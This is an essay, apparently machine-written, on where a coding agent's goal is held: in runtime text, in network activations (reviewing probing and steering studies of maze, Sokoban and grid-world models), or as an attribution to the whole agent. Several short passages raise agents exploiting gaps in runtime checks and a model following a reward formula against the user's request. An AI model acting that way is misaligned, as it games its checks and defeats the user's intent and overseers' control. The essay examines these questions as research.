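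When Claude Code has to summarize a full context, it also re-reads up to five recently modified files, according to Anthropic. It summarizes rules that apply only to certain folders along with the rest of the conversation. Codex users can write their own instructions for the summary, and Vaughan gives an example that keeps decisions and the current to-do list but drops test logs.

A reported bug in Codex shows why storing a goal isn't enough to guide an agent. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal*, writes that after the runtime condenses the context mid-turn, it can stop inserting the prompt that reminds the model of a long-running goal. The goal is still stored, but it no longer affects what the agent does.

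### Which parts track the target

A component *tracks* the target if its output depends on whether the agent has reached it. It only *relays* the target if it passes the text along in the same way in either case. By this standard, most of the runtime relays:

| Component | Tracks or relays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal text | Relays | It reads the same before and after the tests pass |
| Memory and instruction files | Relay | The runtime loads them whatever the state of the work |
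| To-do list | Relays | It shows an item as done only after a model marks it done |
| Codex's rule for continuing | Relays | It acts on the goal's status, and a model decides when that becomes "complete" |
| Retry and budget rules | Neither | They respond to errors and spending |
| Condensed conversation | Relays | It passes on a version of the goal, perhaps with losses |
| Task message to a subagent | Relays | It carries part of the goal in another model's words |
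| Subagent | Tracks its own part | It responds to results, but may not know the full goal |
| Claude Code's evaluator | Tracks | Its verdict depends on the evidence in the conversation |
| Script that runs the tests after each turn | Tracks | Its result depends on the tests themselves |
| Working model | Tracks | It reads the results and chooses its next action accordingly |

Every component that tracks the target, except the script, is a neural network. This is a serious difficulty for the view, because the runtime appears to supervise the model but often relies on a model to judge whether the target has been met. In Codex, the model that did the work also makes this judgment. Claude Code relies on its models even for some counting. To limit a goal to 20 turns, a user writes the limit into the condition. The working model reports its progress, and the evaluator judges from the conversation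 whether the limit has been reached, although the runtime keeps its own count of evaluated turns.

Someone who thinks the goal is in the text can reply that a thermostat's comparator doesn't hold the target temperature either. The dial holds it, and either part can be replaced without changing the other. Claude Code's users can likewise change a setting to switch evaluators without altering the written condition. This reply seems right about where the agent stores its target.

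The condition "all the tests pass" needs more interpretation than a thermostat setting of 72 degrees, because an evaluator must decide whether to count a skipped test or one that passes only on the second try. Two evaluators could give different verdicts on the same condition and conversation, so part of the standard for success is in the network that judges. A script can remove this ambiguity by requiring the test command to finish without an error. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends criteria that leave no room for judgement, such as the number of tests passed. But a script can't easily check whether documentation is clear, and even a perfect check of the tests doesn't choose the next edit.

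*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that more of this work will move into the network. As developers train models on the results of long sequences of tool use, the models can learn when to stop and how to recover instead of relying on separate rules. To-do lists seem to be following this pattern. Anthropic describes an older arrangement in which the model creates items, updates their status and reads the list back, but now reports that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Claude Code provides the list tools by default only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models.

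That doesn't prove the list has moved into the activations, because a newer model may be relying on its own earlier messages, which are also text in the context. /goal moves control the other way, since it adds a stored condition to models that could already decide when to stop. Both trends could continue. The concern in the paper is that a model under strong pressure to get results may learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. Outside controls could still limit what the agent does then, but they wouldn't determine what it was aiming for.

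### Whether a system can want what none of its parts wants

In a coding agent, the goal file does nothing by itself, and the runtime would pass along any text. The model would work towards something else if it were given a different sentence. So it isn't obvious that any part of the agent has the goal of making the tests pass.

AI safety researchers have debated a general version of this problem. Under one proposal, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of how it works inside. Supporters of this definition expect any system that succeeds at long, difficult tasks to want things in this sense, because nobody can plan for every surprise and the system has to keep correcting its course towards some target.

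Critics respond that a model can be very good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" without wanting X, since it would answer just as well about Y. A simple program could ask the question again after every surprise. Together, the program and the model would overcome obstacles to X, and a person could redirect them by replacing X in the prompt. A familiar comparison is a company, which can pursue a long-term aim that few of its employees care about. Another is a doctor who plans the care of a patient in a coma around the patient's known wishes.

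Several participants think the answer depends on what one counts as part of the system. The model alone may be like a calculator, which answers whatever question it gets without trying to bring anything about. The model and runtime together form a system that works around a locked file, installs a missing package and continues until the tests pass. By the behavioural definition, that system wants the tests to pass, even if none of its parts does.

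Supporters of the behavioural definition also reply that finding good answers to hard questions takes a search, and that a model capable of such a search may have aims of its own, which needn't match the ones in the prompt. But planning for a goal doesn't require having it, since people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it. Whether training can produce strong planners with no aims of their own is an empirical question.

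Much of the disagreement is about what an agent does after someone edits the text that states its goal. If it reliably pursues the new goal, an overseer can control what the whole system pursues by controlling a file, and it matters less whether the model has goals of its own. If the agent keeps pursuing the old goal, or pursues one that nobody wrote down, some of its direction comes from the model.

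## The view that the goal is held in the network's activations

Goal text can affect what an agent does only through the activations the network computes from it. On one view, some of those activations represent the outcome the agent is supposed to bring about, and the network uses them to select the agent's actions. The goal text would then be like an order to a builder, who forms her own idea of the finished wall and lays bricks to match it.

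The case for this view is clearest in networks that play games, because they have no written goal. The network receives a picture of the game and returns a move. The program around it contains no description of winning, and the network receives no score after training. If it still reaches a target from many starting points, around walls it has not encountered before, then whatever directs it must be in its weights and activations. A state that marks the target, together with a way of finding routes, would cover every situation. Training could in principle have produced a separate trigger for each situation instead, but most games have far too many situations for that.

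The argument is weaker for language models. A language model can draw on the prompt again each time it produces a token, so it has less need for an internal state representing the target. Finding out whether it forms one anyway requires experiments.

### Reading and editing activations

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records some activations each time, and labels each recording with the information she is interested in, such as whether the target was to the left or the right. She trains the probe to predict the labels and then tests it on new inputs. A *linear* probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score,

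$$l_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\, g_i,$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. The highest score wins. If $g = (2, 1)$ and the weights are $(1, 0)$ for "left" and $(0, 3)$ for "right", the scores are 2 and 3, and the probe answers "right". A non-linear probe is usually a small neural network called a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP. It can find information that depends on combinations of activations and that no weighted sum would reveal.

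The extra power creates a risk that the probe will compute something the network did not. Suppose the activations record only the walls of a maze and the position of the exit. A powerful probe could learn to compute the route from these, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the plan to the network. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input to see whether it does as well, or by varying the probe's size. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a third check, a control task with arbitrary labels that a probe can predict only by memorising them. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be, and therefore uses both simple and complex probes.

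Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations and watch what the network does. They can set an activation's value by hand, copy activations from a different run, or add the probe's weights for a different answer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as *causally representing* a plan if a simple model can extract the network's future moves from its activations, and changing the activations changes those moves as the model predicts.

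A probe for "the goal" could succeed by detecting where the target is, that the target is wanted, or what to do next. For the coding agent, these might be that the failing test is in the login folder, that the test passing is the outcome to aim for, and that the next command should open a certain file. A state that gives the target's location may be purely descriptive, since an agent can represent where something is without aiming for it. A state that gives the next command may just trigger that command. Only a state that marks the outcome as wanted would settle where the agent's goal is.

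### A network that finds cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number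 of steps to it.

About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected them and found eleven in which the location of the high values matched the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most probable move at the square where the routes separate changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. These channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

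The researchers also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value by hand. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked for every square, they removed the cheese and calculated

$$\bar{p} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$ of the direct route to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, $\bar{p}$ averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At a steady 0.647 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a detour about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

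When the edit works, the edited state meets much of Ward's standard for a goal representation. Moving the high value changes the network's destination, and the network takes different turns to get there in different mazes. But the network sometimes did not go to the place the edit marked, just as it sometimes did not go to real cheese. The channels encode the target's location, and whether the network goes there depends on other features of the maze. The experiment therefore establishes that a state representing the target's location helps steer the network, but it does not explain why the network goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another.

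### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban requires more foresight. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. Two research groups studied a type of network called DRC, which runs its three layers three times before each move. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or an explicit model of how moves change the board.

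In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict what would later happen at a square of the board, using only the activations at that square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe read only 32 activations and had 160 parameters, so it could do little planning itself. These probes did far better than probes that read the raw board.

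The probes' predictions across the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when they met an obstacle. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, the decoded routes came to match its later moves more closely.

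To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" weights to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. Depending on the layer, 90.1% to 98.8% of edits succeeded when the choice concerned the agent's own path, and 56.2% to 80.6% when it concerned a box's path. Adding random weights of similar size succeeded at most 33.7% of the time. Since the edited agent still got every box onto a target, the edits had changed its plan but not the goal the plan served, which must be held somewhere else.

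Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used harder levels and tried more probes, including one for the next target. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. The effect is the percentage of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended, and the best case counts any of several alternatives.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect of edits | Best case |
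|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next target comes closest to reading a goal, and it did worst on every measure. The network might still represent a goal in a form that a linear probe can't read well. In most cases, when the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it formed a better one and followed that, which suggests that something outlasts any particular plan. A state that gave the value of each plan could explain how the network tells better plans from worse ones, but the researchers' probe for value didn't find one.

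In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's channels and connections instead of relying on probes. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store the plan. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there, or the agent, will move right. Clearing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels also steered the network better than editing through the earlier probes, with a best-case rate of 53.2% for the agent's direction, compared with 20.7%. The researchers' explanation is that the probes had given weight to channels that only correlated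 with the plan.

Eight of the other 37 channels mark the positions of objects, mostly targets. The small effect of clearing that group doesn't show that the network can work without the targets' positions, because it receives the board as input again at every step and can recompute the channels.

The researchers also traced how the plan forms. Learned connections start a route next to each box and each target and lengthen it square by square. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers multiplied the connections that lengthen routes by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

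Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a *mesa-optimizer*, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. They compare the values in the plan channels to estimates of future reward, because targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones. The match is loose, since training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every move but the values don't fall as a route gets longer. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

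The evidence for an internal plan is strong here, and the object channels show where the targets are. It's harder to find activations that mark the targets as goals, and the network may not need them. The targets were goals in every training level, so a fixed connection in the weights from "target here" to "start a route here" is enough. A network with only one purpose may therefore have its plan in the activations and its preference for the targets in the weights.

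### A language model's map of a grid

A language model can receive a different task in every prompt, so a fixed connection to one kind of target wouldn't be enough. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goal-related states in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model received a grid drawn in text, with one token per square and letters marking its own position and the goal. It reasoned in words and then moved one square up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

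The researchers read activations at layers 7, 15 and 23, first at three formatting tokens that end the prompt and introduce the model's reply, and again at the same kind of tokens between the reasoning and the move. These tokens are the same for every grid, so any information about the grid in their activations has to come from the model's processing of the earlier text.

Their main probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one square and predicts whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding beyond the edge of a small grid. Repeating this for every square gives a decoded map, which they call a *cognitive map*. An MLP probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe identified 39.1% on the same grids. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

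The gap may say more about the probe than about the model. Dimofte and colleagues, who used a similar design, point out that a linear probe can't adjust its reading to the square in question. Its score for "goal" at the square $(x, y)$ is

$$l_{\text{goal}} = w \cdot g + u x + v y + b,$$

so the difference in score between two squares depends only on their coordinates. If the probe gives the top right square a higher "goal" score than the bottom left in one grid, it does so in every grid, wherever the goal is. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test of whether the map is linear.

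The MLP probe labelled 83% to 99% of true goal squares as "goal" and 72% to 100% of agent squares as "agent", depending on grid size. But it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares. This may be partly because the researchers repeated training examples of rare squares until every type was equally common, which tends to make a probe label too many squares as goals. The most probable square for each label was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The positions of walls were much less clear.

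The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% after. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with the same model on a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. For states that the probe hadn't trained on, its best guess at the agent's position was within one step of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. The model may use the map early on and then keep mainly what it needs for the next move. If it planned from the map throughout, one might expect the map to become more accurate as it reasoned.

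Results for a *plan decoder* fit that explanation. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same activations. The decoder predicts all ten at once, so it can't use its earlier predictions to guess later moves. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning than after. Before reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

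Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but a decoder could beat that without reading any plan, by learning that paths often continue in a straight line. To check whether the decoder was finding the routes itself, the researchers compared versions with one, two and four layers. The largest wasn't consistently better, which counts against this, though a larger decoder may also do worse because 3,000 examples are too few to train it. The results are good evidence that the activations encode the next move, but weaker evidence that they encode a plan of several steps.

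### Errors that fit the decoded map

An agent that moves the wrong way may not be pursuing the goal, or it may have an inaccurate picture of where things are. Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to separate these cases. At each step, they checked whether the model's move was among the best moves on the map decoded from before its reasoning. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

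This would be strong evidence if the model acted on the decoded map whenever the map and the true grid disagreed. The paper's appendix gives the reverse figure, the share of moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right on the true grid, and together the figures allow a rough count for every 1,000 moves:

| Grid size | Right only on the decoded map | Right only on the true grid |
|---|---|---|
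| 7 by 7 | about 13 | about 86 |
| 15 by 15 | about 128 | about 131 |

When the true grid and the decoded map favored different moves, the model's moves matched the true grid as often as the map on large grids, and far more often on small grids. The most likely reason is that the decoded map doesn't accurately capture whatever the model uses. The model can also refer back to the drawing in the prompt while it reasons, after the point where the researchers decoded the map. Some wrong moves would also match an inaccurate map by chance, since there are only four moves and two of them are often equally good. The 57.9% is therefore consistent with the model making sensible moves based on a mistaken map, but it doesn't show that most of the errors arise that way.

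### Whether any state marks the target as wanted

In all of these grids, the model is told to go to the square marked G, so a probe that seems to find the goal may have found only the position of the letter G. Arghal and colleagues show that the model's activations encode the approximate position of that square and, particularly after reasoning, the next move, but they don't show that the activations represent that square as the goal. A better test would put two letters on the grid and vary which one is given as the destination in the prompt. A representation of the goal should change with the prompt, while a representation of G's position should stay the same.

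A probe for the distance to the goal gives slightly better evidence for this view, because in these grids a shorter distance means a higher value. The probe was off by about three steps on average, and by a little less after reasoning. But distance is still a fact about the grid, and a model could also represent the distance to a square it was avoiding.

Okcu and colleagues tried to recover the model's preferences directly. They gave each state $s$ a value $V(s)$, calculated as a weighted sum of the model's average activations in that state, and assumed that the model tends to move to states with higher values:

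$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{V(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{V(s_{a'})}},$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. If one neighbouring state has a value of 1 and the other three have 0, the model should choose that one about 48% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the weights to fit the model's actual moves. On moves held back for testing, the values predicted 29.2% correctly with activations from before the reasoning and 45.2% with activations from after it. The first figure is barely above the 25% that guessing would give. When they fitted the same kind of values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own, the fit was much better, so the activations do contain what a planner would need in order to rank the states. Even a perfect fit would only summarise what the model chooses, because the method selects the values to match its choices.

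In the most recent grid-world study, Dimofte and colleagues examined activations during the reasoning itself. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to produce, to find tokens where words about direction were most probable. They then cut off GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at such tokens and made it answer immediately. Linear probes predicted the answer with 80% accuracy and MLP probes with 86%. Probes for whether the goal was to the left or right reached 88% and 93%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers note that a goal on the left usually means a move to the left, so the left/right result doesn't separate the goal from the plan. Probes for the whole grid did poorly at these tokens, as one would expect if the model attends back to the prompt instead of keeping a map in its activations.

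Other new methods describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes oracles trained on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received. An overseer could ask an oracle what an agent is trying to do. But because an oracle is far more powerful than an MLP probe, it is harder to tell whether its answer comes from the activations or is a guess.

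Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together at Anthropic. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the description already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the difference between the two rebuilt activations to edit the model. The edit changed the rhyme about half the time, and in one case the line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The activation represented an ending the model had not yet reached, and the words leading up to it changed to fit the new ending. This makes the activation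 a better candidate for a small goal than anything in the grid studies, though the edit may partly have worked by making "mouse" more likely in general.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token, then edited the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit. The descriptions often contain false details, so this change in behaviour is better evidence than their wording. It shows that a state containing information about what earns reward can influence the model's choice. That state could still be just a record of what the formula rewards. The tendency to produce whatever the formula rewards, even against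 the user's request, would then lie outside the edited state, perhaps in the weights.

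## The view that goals are attributed to the whole agent and have no location

Researchers have found maps and plans inside networks more easily than any state that marks a target as wanted. Followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett think that wanting something is a pattern in what a whole system does, which could explain this, since there may be no such state to find. On this view, a coding agent wants the tests to pass if assuming so is a good way to predict its behaviour. No single component would then have the goal, just as no single player on a football team has the team's lead.

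### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. With the *physical stance*, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. With the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would then lose a rook and doesn't want to.

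Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. In his view, beliefs are objective, but we can detect them only by using the strategy and confirm them only by its success. He rejects the idea that examining the body could settle whether someone has a belief, as it could for a virus. He also rejects the idea that the answer depends on the observer's interests, as it does for style.

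Lederman and Mahowald call this kind of view *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. They note that very simple creatures could then have beliefs and desires. Dennett applies the strategy of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires even to clams and thermostats, though we can predict a thermostat's behaviour just as well from how it is designed to work (the "design stance").

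*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes the intentional stance as a natural fit for coding agents, which seem to have beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to follow their current plan. But the paper also raises difficulties: the user supplies the goal, each session starts from nothing, and the behaviour comes from a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The most serious difficulty it raises is that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to attribute one stable goal to the model.

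They suggest two possible replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own goals, or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the behaviour in all of them. For the agent with the failing tests, "it wants the tests to pass" better predicts its next command, while "it wants to please the user" applies to more sessions but predicts behaviour in each less precisely. So the goal we attribute depends partly on what we count as the agent.

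Interpretationists need more than a model's stated preferences to attribute a goal to it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment on models that report preferring some outcomes to others, such as more lives saved. The models were given tasks in which they could vary the quality of their work. Quality changed when the prompt urged the model to try harder, gave it a role or hinted at harm, but not when the model could bring about the outcomes it had said it preferred.

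### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Whereas the causal definition of an agent gives a yes or no, their measure gives a degree. In their simplest example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or its right and then goes one way or the other. To score the hypothesis that it wants the cheese, they imagine a range of mice that pursue cheese with different degrees of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single decision, an imaginary mouse in situation $s$ chooses option $d$ with probability

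$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where $U$ is the utility of the result. At $\beta = 0$ the mouse chooses at random, and at high values of $\beta$ it nearly always makes the best choice. The score of the real mouse, with policy $\pi$ and $n$ options, is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

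MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better the best-fitting imaginary mouse predicts the real one than random guessing does.

Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1, missing it is worth −1, and the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, so the average logarithm of its predictions is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative and the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

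Researchers can calculate the score without knowing anything about the mouse's brain, but they have to choose which outcomes to consider. Any policy that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and his co-authors therefore say that scoring a language model against the text it produces wouldn't be very informative.

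The paper also proves that the measure can't always separate ends from means. If an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for goals about that step as for goals about the outcome. For example, a coding agent that can affect test results only through a project's files will score at least as high for producing some arrangement of those files as for passing the tests.

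A low MEG score can mean that the mouse doesn't much want the cheese or that it is bad at getting it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

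Here $R_{\pi}$ is the model's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best result within the model's abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but every measurement contains some error. Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm. If a model could average 17 cm by measuring as well as it can, but averages 16.5 cm, its score is $1.5/2 = 0.75$.

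The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate one block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. All the models, which date from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", but still performed well below its ability.

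A model that stops measuring early may be weakly pursuing the goal of building the tallest tower, or fully pursuing a different goal, such as building a tall tower quickly, since developers sometimes train models to be brief and finish on time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say their score covers only the goal stated in the prompt.

### Several goals for one behaviour

The tower is an example of a general problem that *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) treats mathematically. The paper describes a system's beliefs and goal together, as an imagined environment with a success signal that the system can't see. An observer may attribute this combination to the system if the system's behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

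Every system fits at least one such description, because any behaviour is optimal in an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does. More than one nontrivial description can also fit the same behaviour. A mouse that goes right may want the cheese and believe it is on the right, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the left. Researchers who infer a goal from behaviour usually know the environment and have to work out only the goal. Here both are unknown, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

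More testing wouldn't solve this, because the proofs already assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. The proofs also show that any system that doesn't act randomly has a description under which its behaviour is the only optimal one. But the same may be true under other descriptions, so the observer can't tell from this which description is correct.

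Goals can also affect how the attributed beliefs change over time. If a system needs to succeed only once, its next action matters only if it hasn't already succeeded. When it receives new information, one permissible way to update its attributed beliefs is therefore to apply the standard rule of probability and also assume that it hasn't succeeded yet. An observer could then describe the system as sure that it had failed, when it was only acting as its goal required.

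Dennett's informal rules are stricter. He assumes that a system believes the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests, and he requires a special explanation for any false belief. If the mouse has just seen the cheese on its right, we would need a reason to say that it believes the cheese is on the left. This rules out many strange combinations of beliefs and goals. But to apply these rules, we must already know the system's interests, which are what we are trying to find out.

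### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think that a score like MEG reveals how well a researcher's model fits a system, and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. They argue for this partly with variations on the mouse:

- In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that is searching for it looks the same as one that is wandering about.
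- If a stone takes the mouse's place, it can't move, so its behaviour is both random and the best it can do. It would seem to crave cheese.
- If a black hole takes the place of the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, nothing distinguishes a mouse that collects black holes from one that moves at random.

The first two cases are only weak objections to MEG. It gives a score of 0 for any outcome that a system can't affect, so neither the stone nor the mouse in the empty maze counts as pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but object that in the empty maze 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours come out as equally goal-directed. That seems acceptable if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, since we can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a maze that has none. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that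 the measure that allows for capability could handle these cases, but for the stone its formula divides zero by zero, so the score is undefined.

The black hole raises a bigger problem, because the score can change with what the researcher records even when the mouse stays the same. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of reaching the black hole. If the researcher also records which side the mouse entered from, the same mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of entering from the left.

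The same difficulty arises in deciding how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it is unclear whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a general way to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or the same goal with one more condition. The coding agent's goal, for example, might be "all the tests pass" or "all the tests pass and nobody has weakened them".

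An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how a measure can favour one specification over another. They calculated the best policy for crossing a small grid to a goal area, which they widened from one square to up to four. As the area grew, the policy's score for its intended goal fell, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Its highest score for any goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest squares of the area, and the goal of reaching only those squares predicted this behaviour better. A researcher who didn't know the real goal might attribute one that was too narrow.

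People's goals have similar gaps. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer had no number in mind, but putting a desire into words can make people state it more precisely than they held it. Similarly, a developer who asks an agent to make the tests pass may not have decided whether a skipped test counts. If neither she nor the agent has decided, a measure of the goal that gives no definite answer may be accurate.

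Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that most of these measures assume a single agent. With two mice that respond to each other's choices, the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. They therefore recommend observing agents in realistic simulations without scoring each one. They acknowledge, however, that being unable to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

There is also some evidence that the scores reflect something in the models. The models Everitt and his co-authors tested ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly also on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. That would be surprising if the scores depended only on how the researchers set up each task. All the tests used blocks, though, so it isn't clear that the order would be the same for other kinds of work.

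### The criticism of Xu and Rivera's probes

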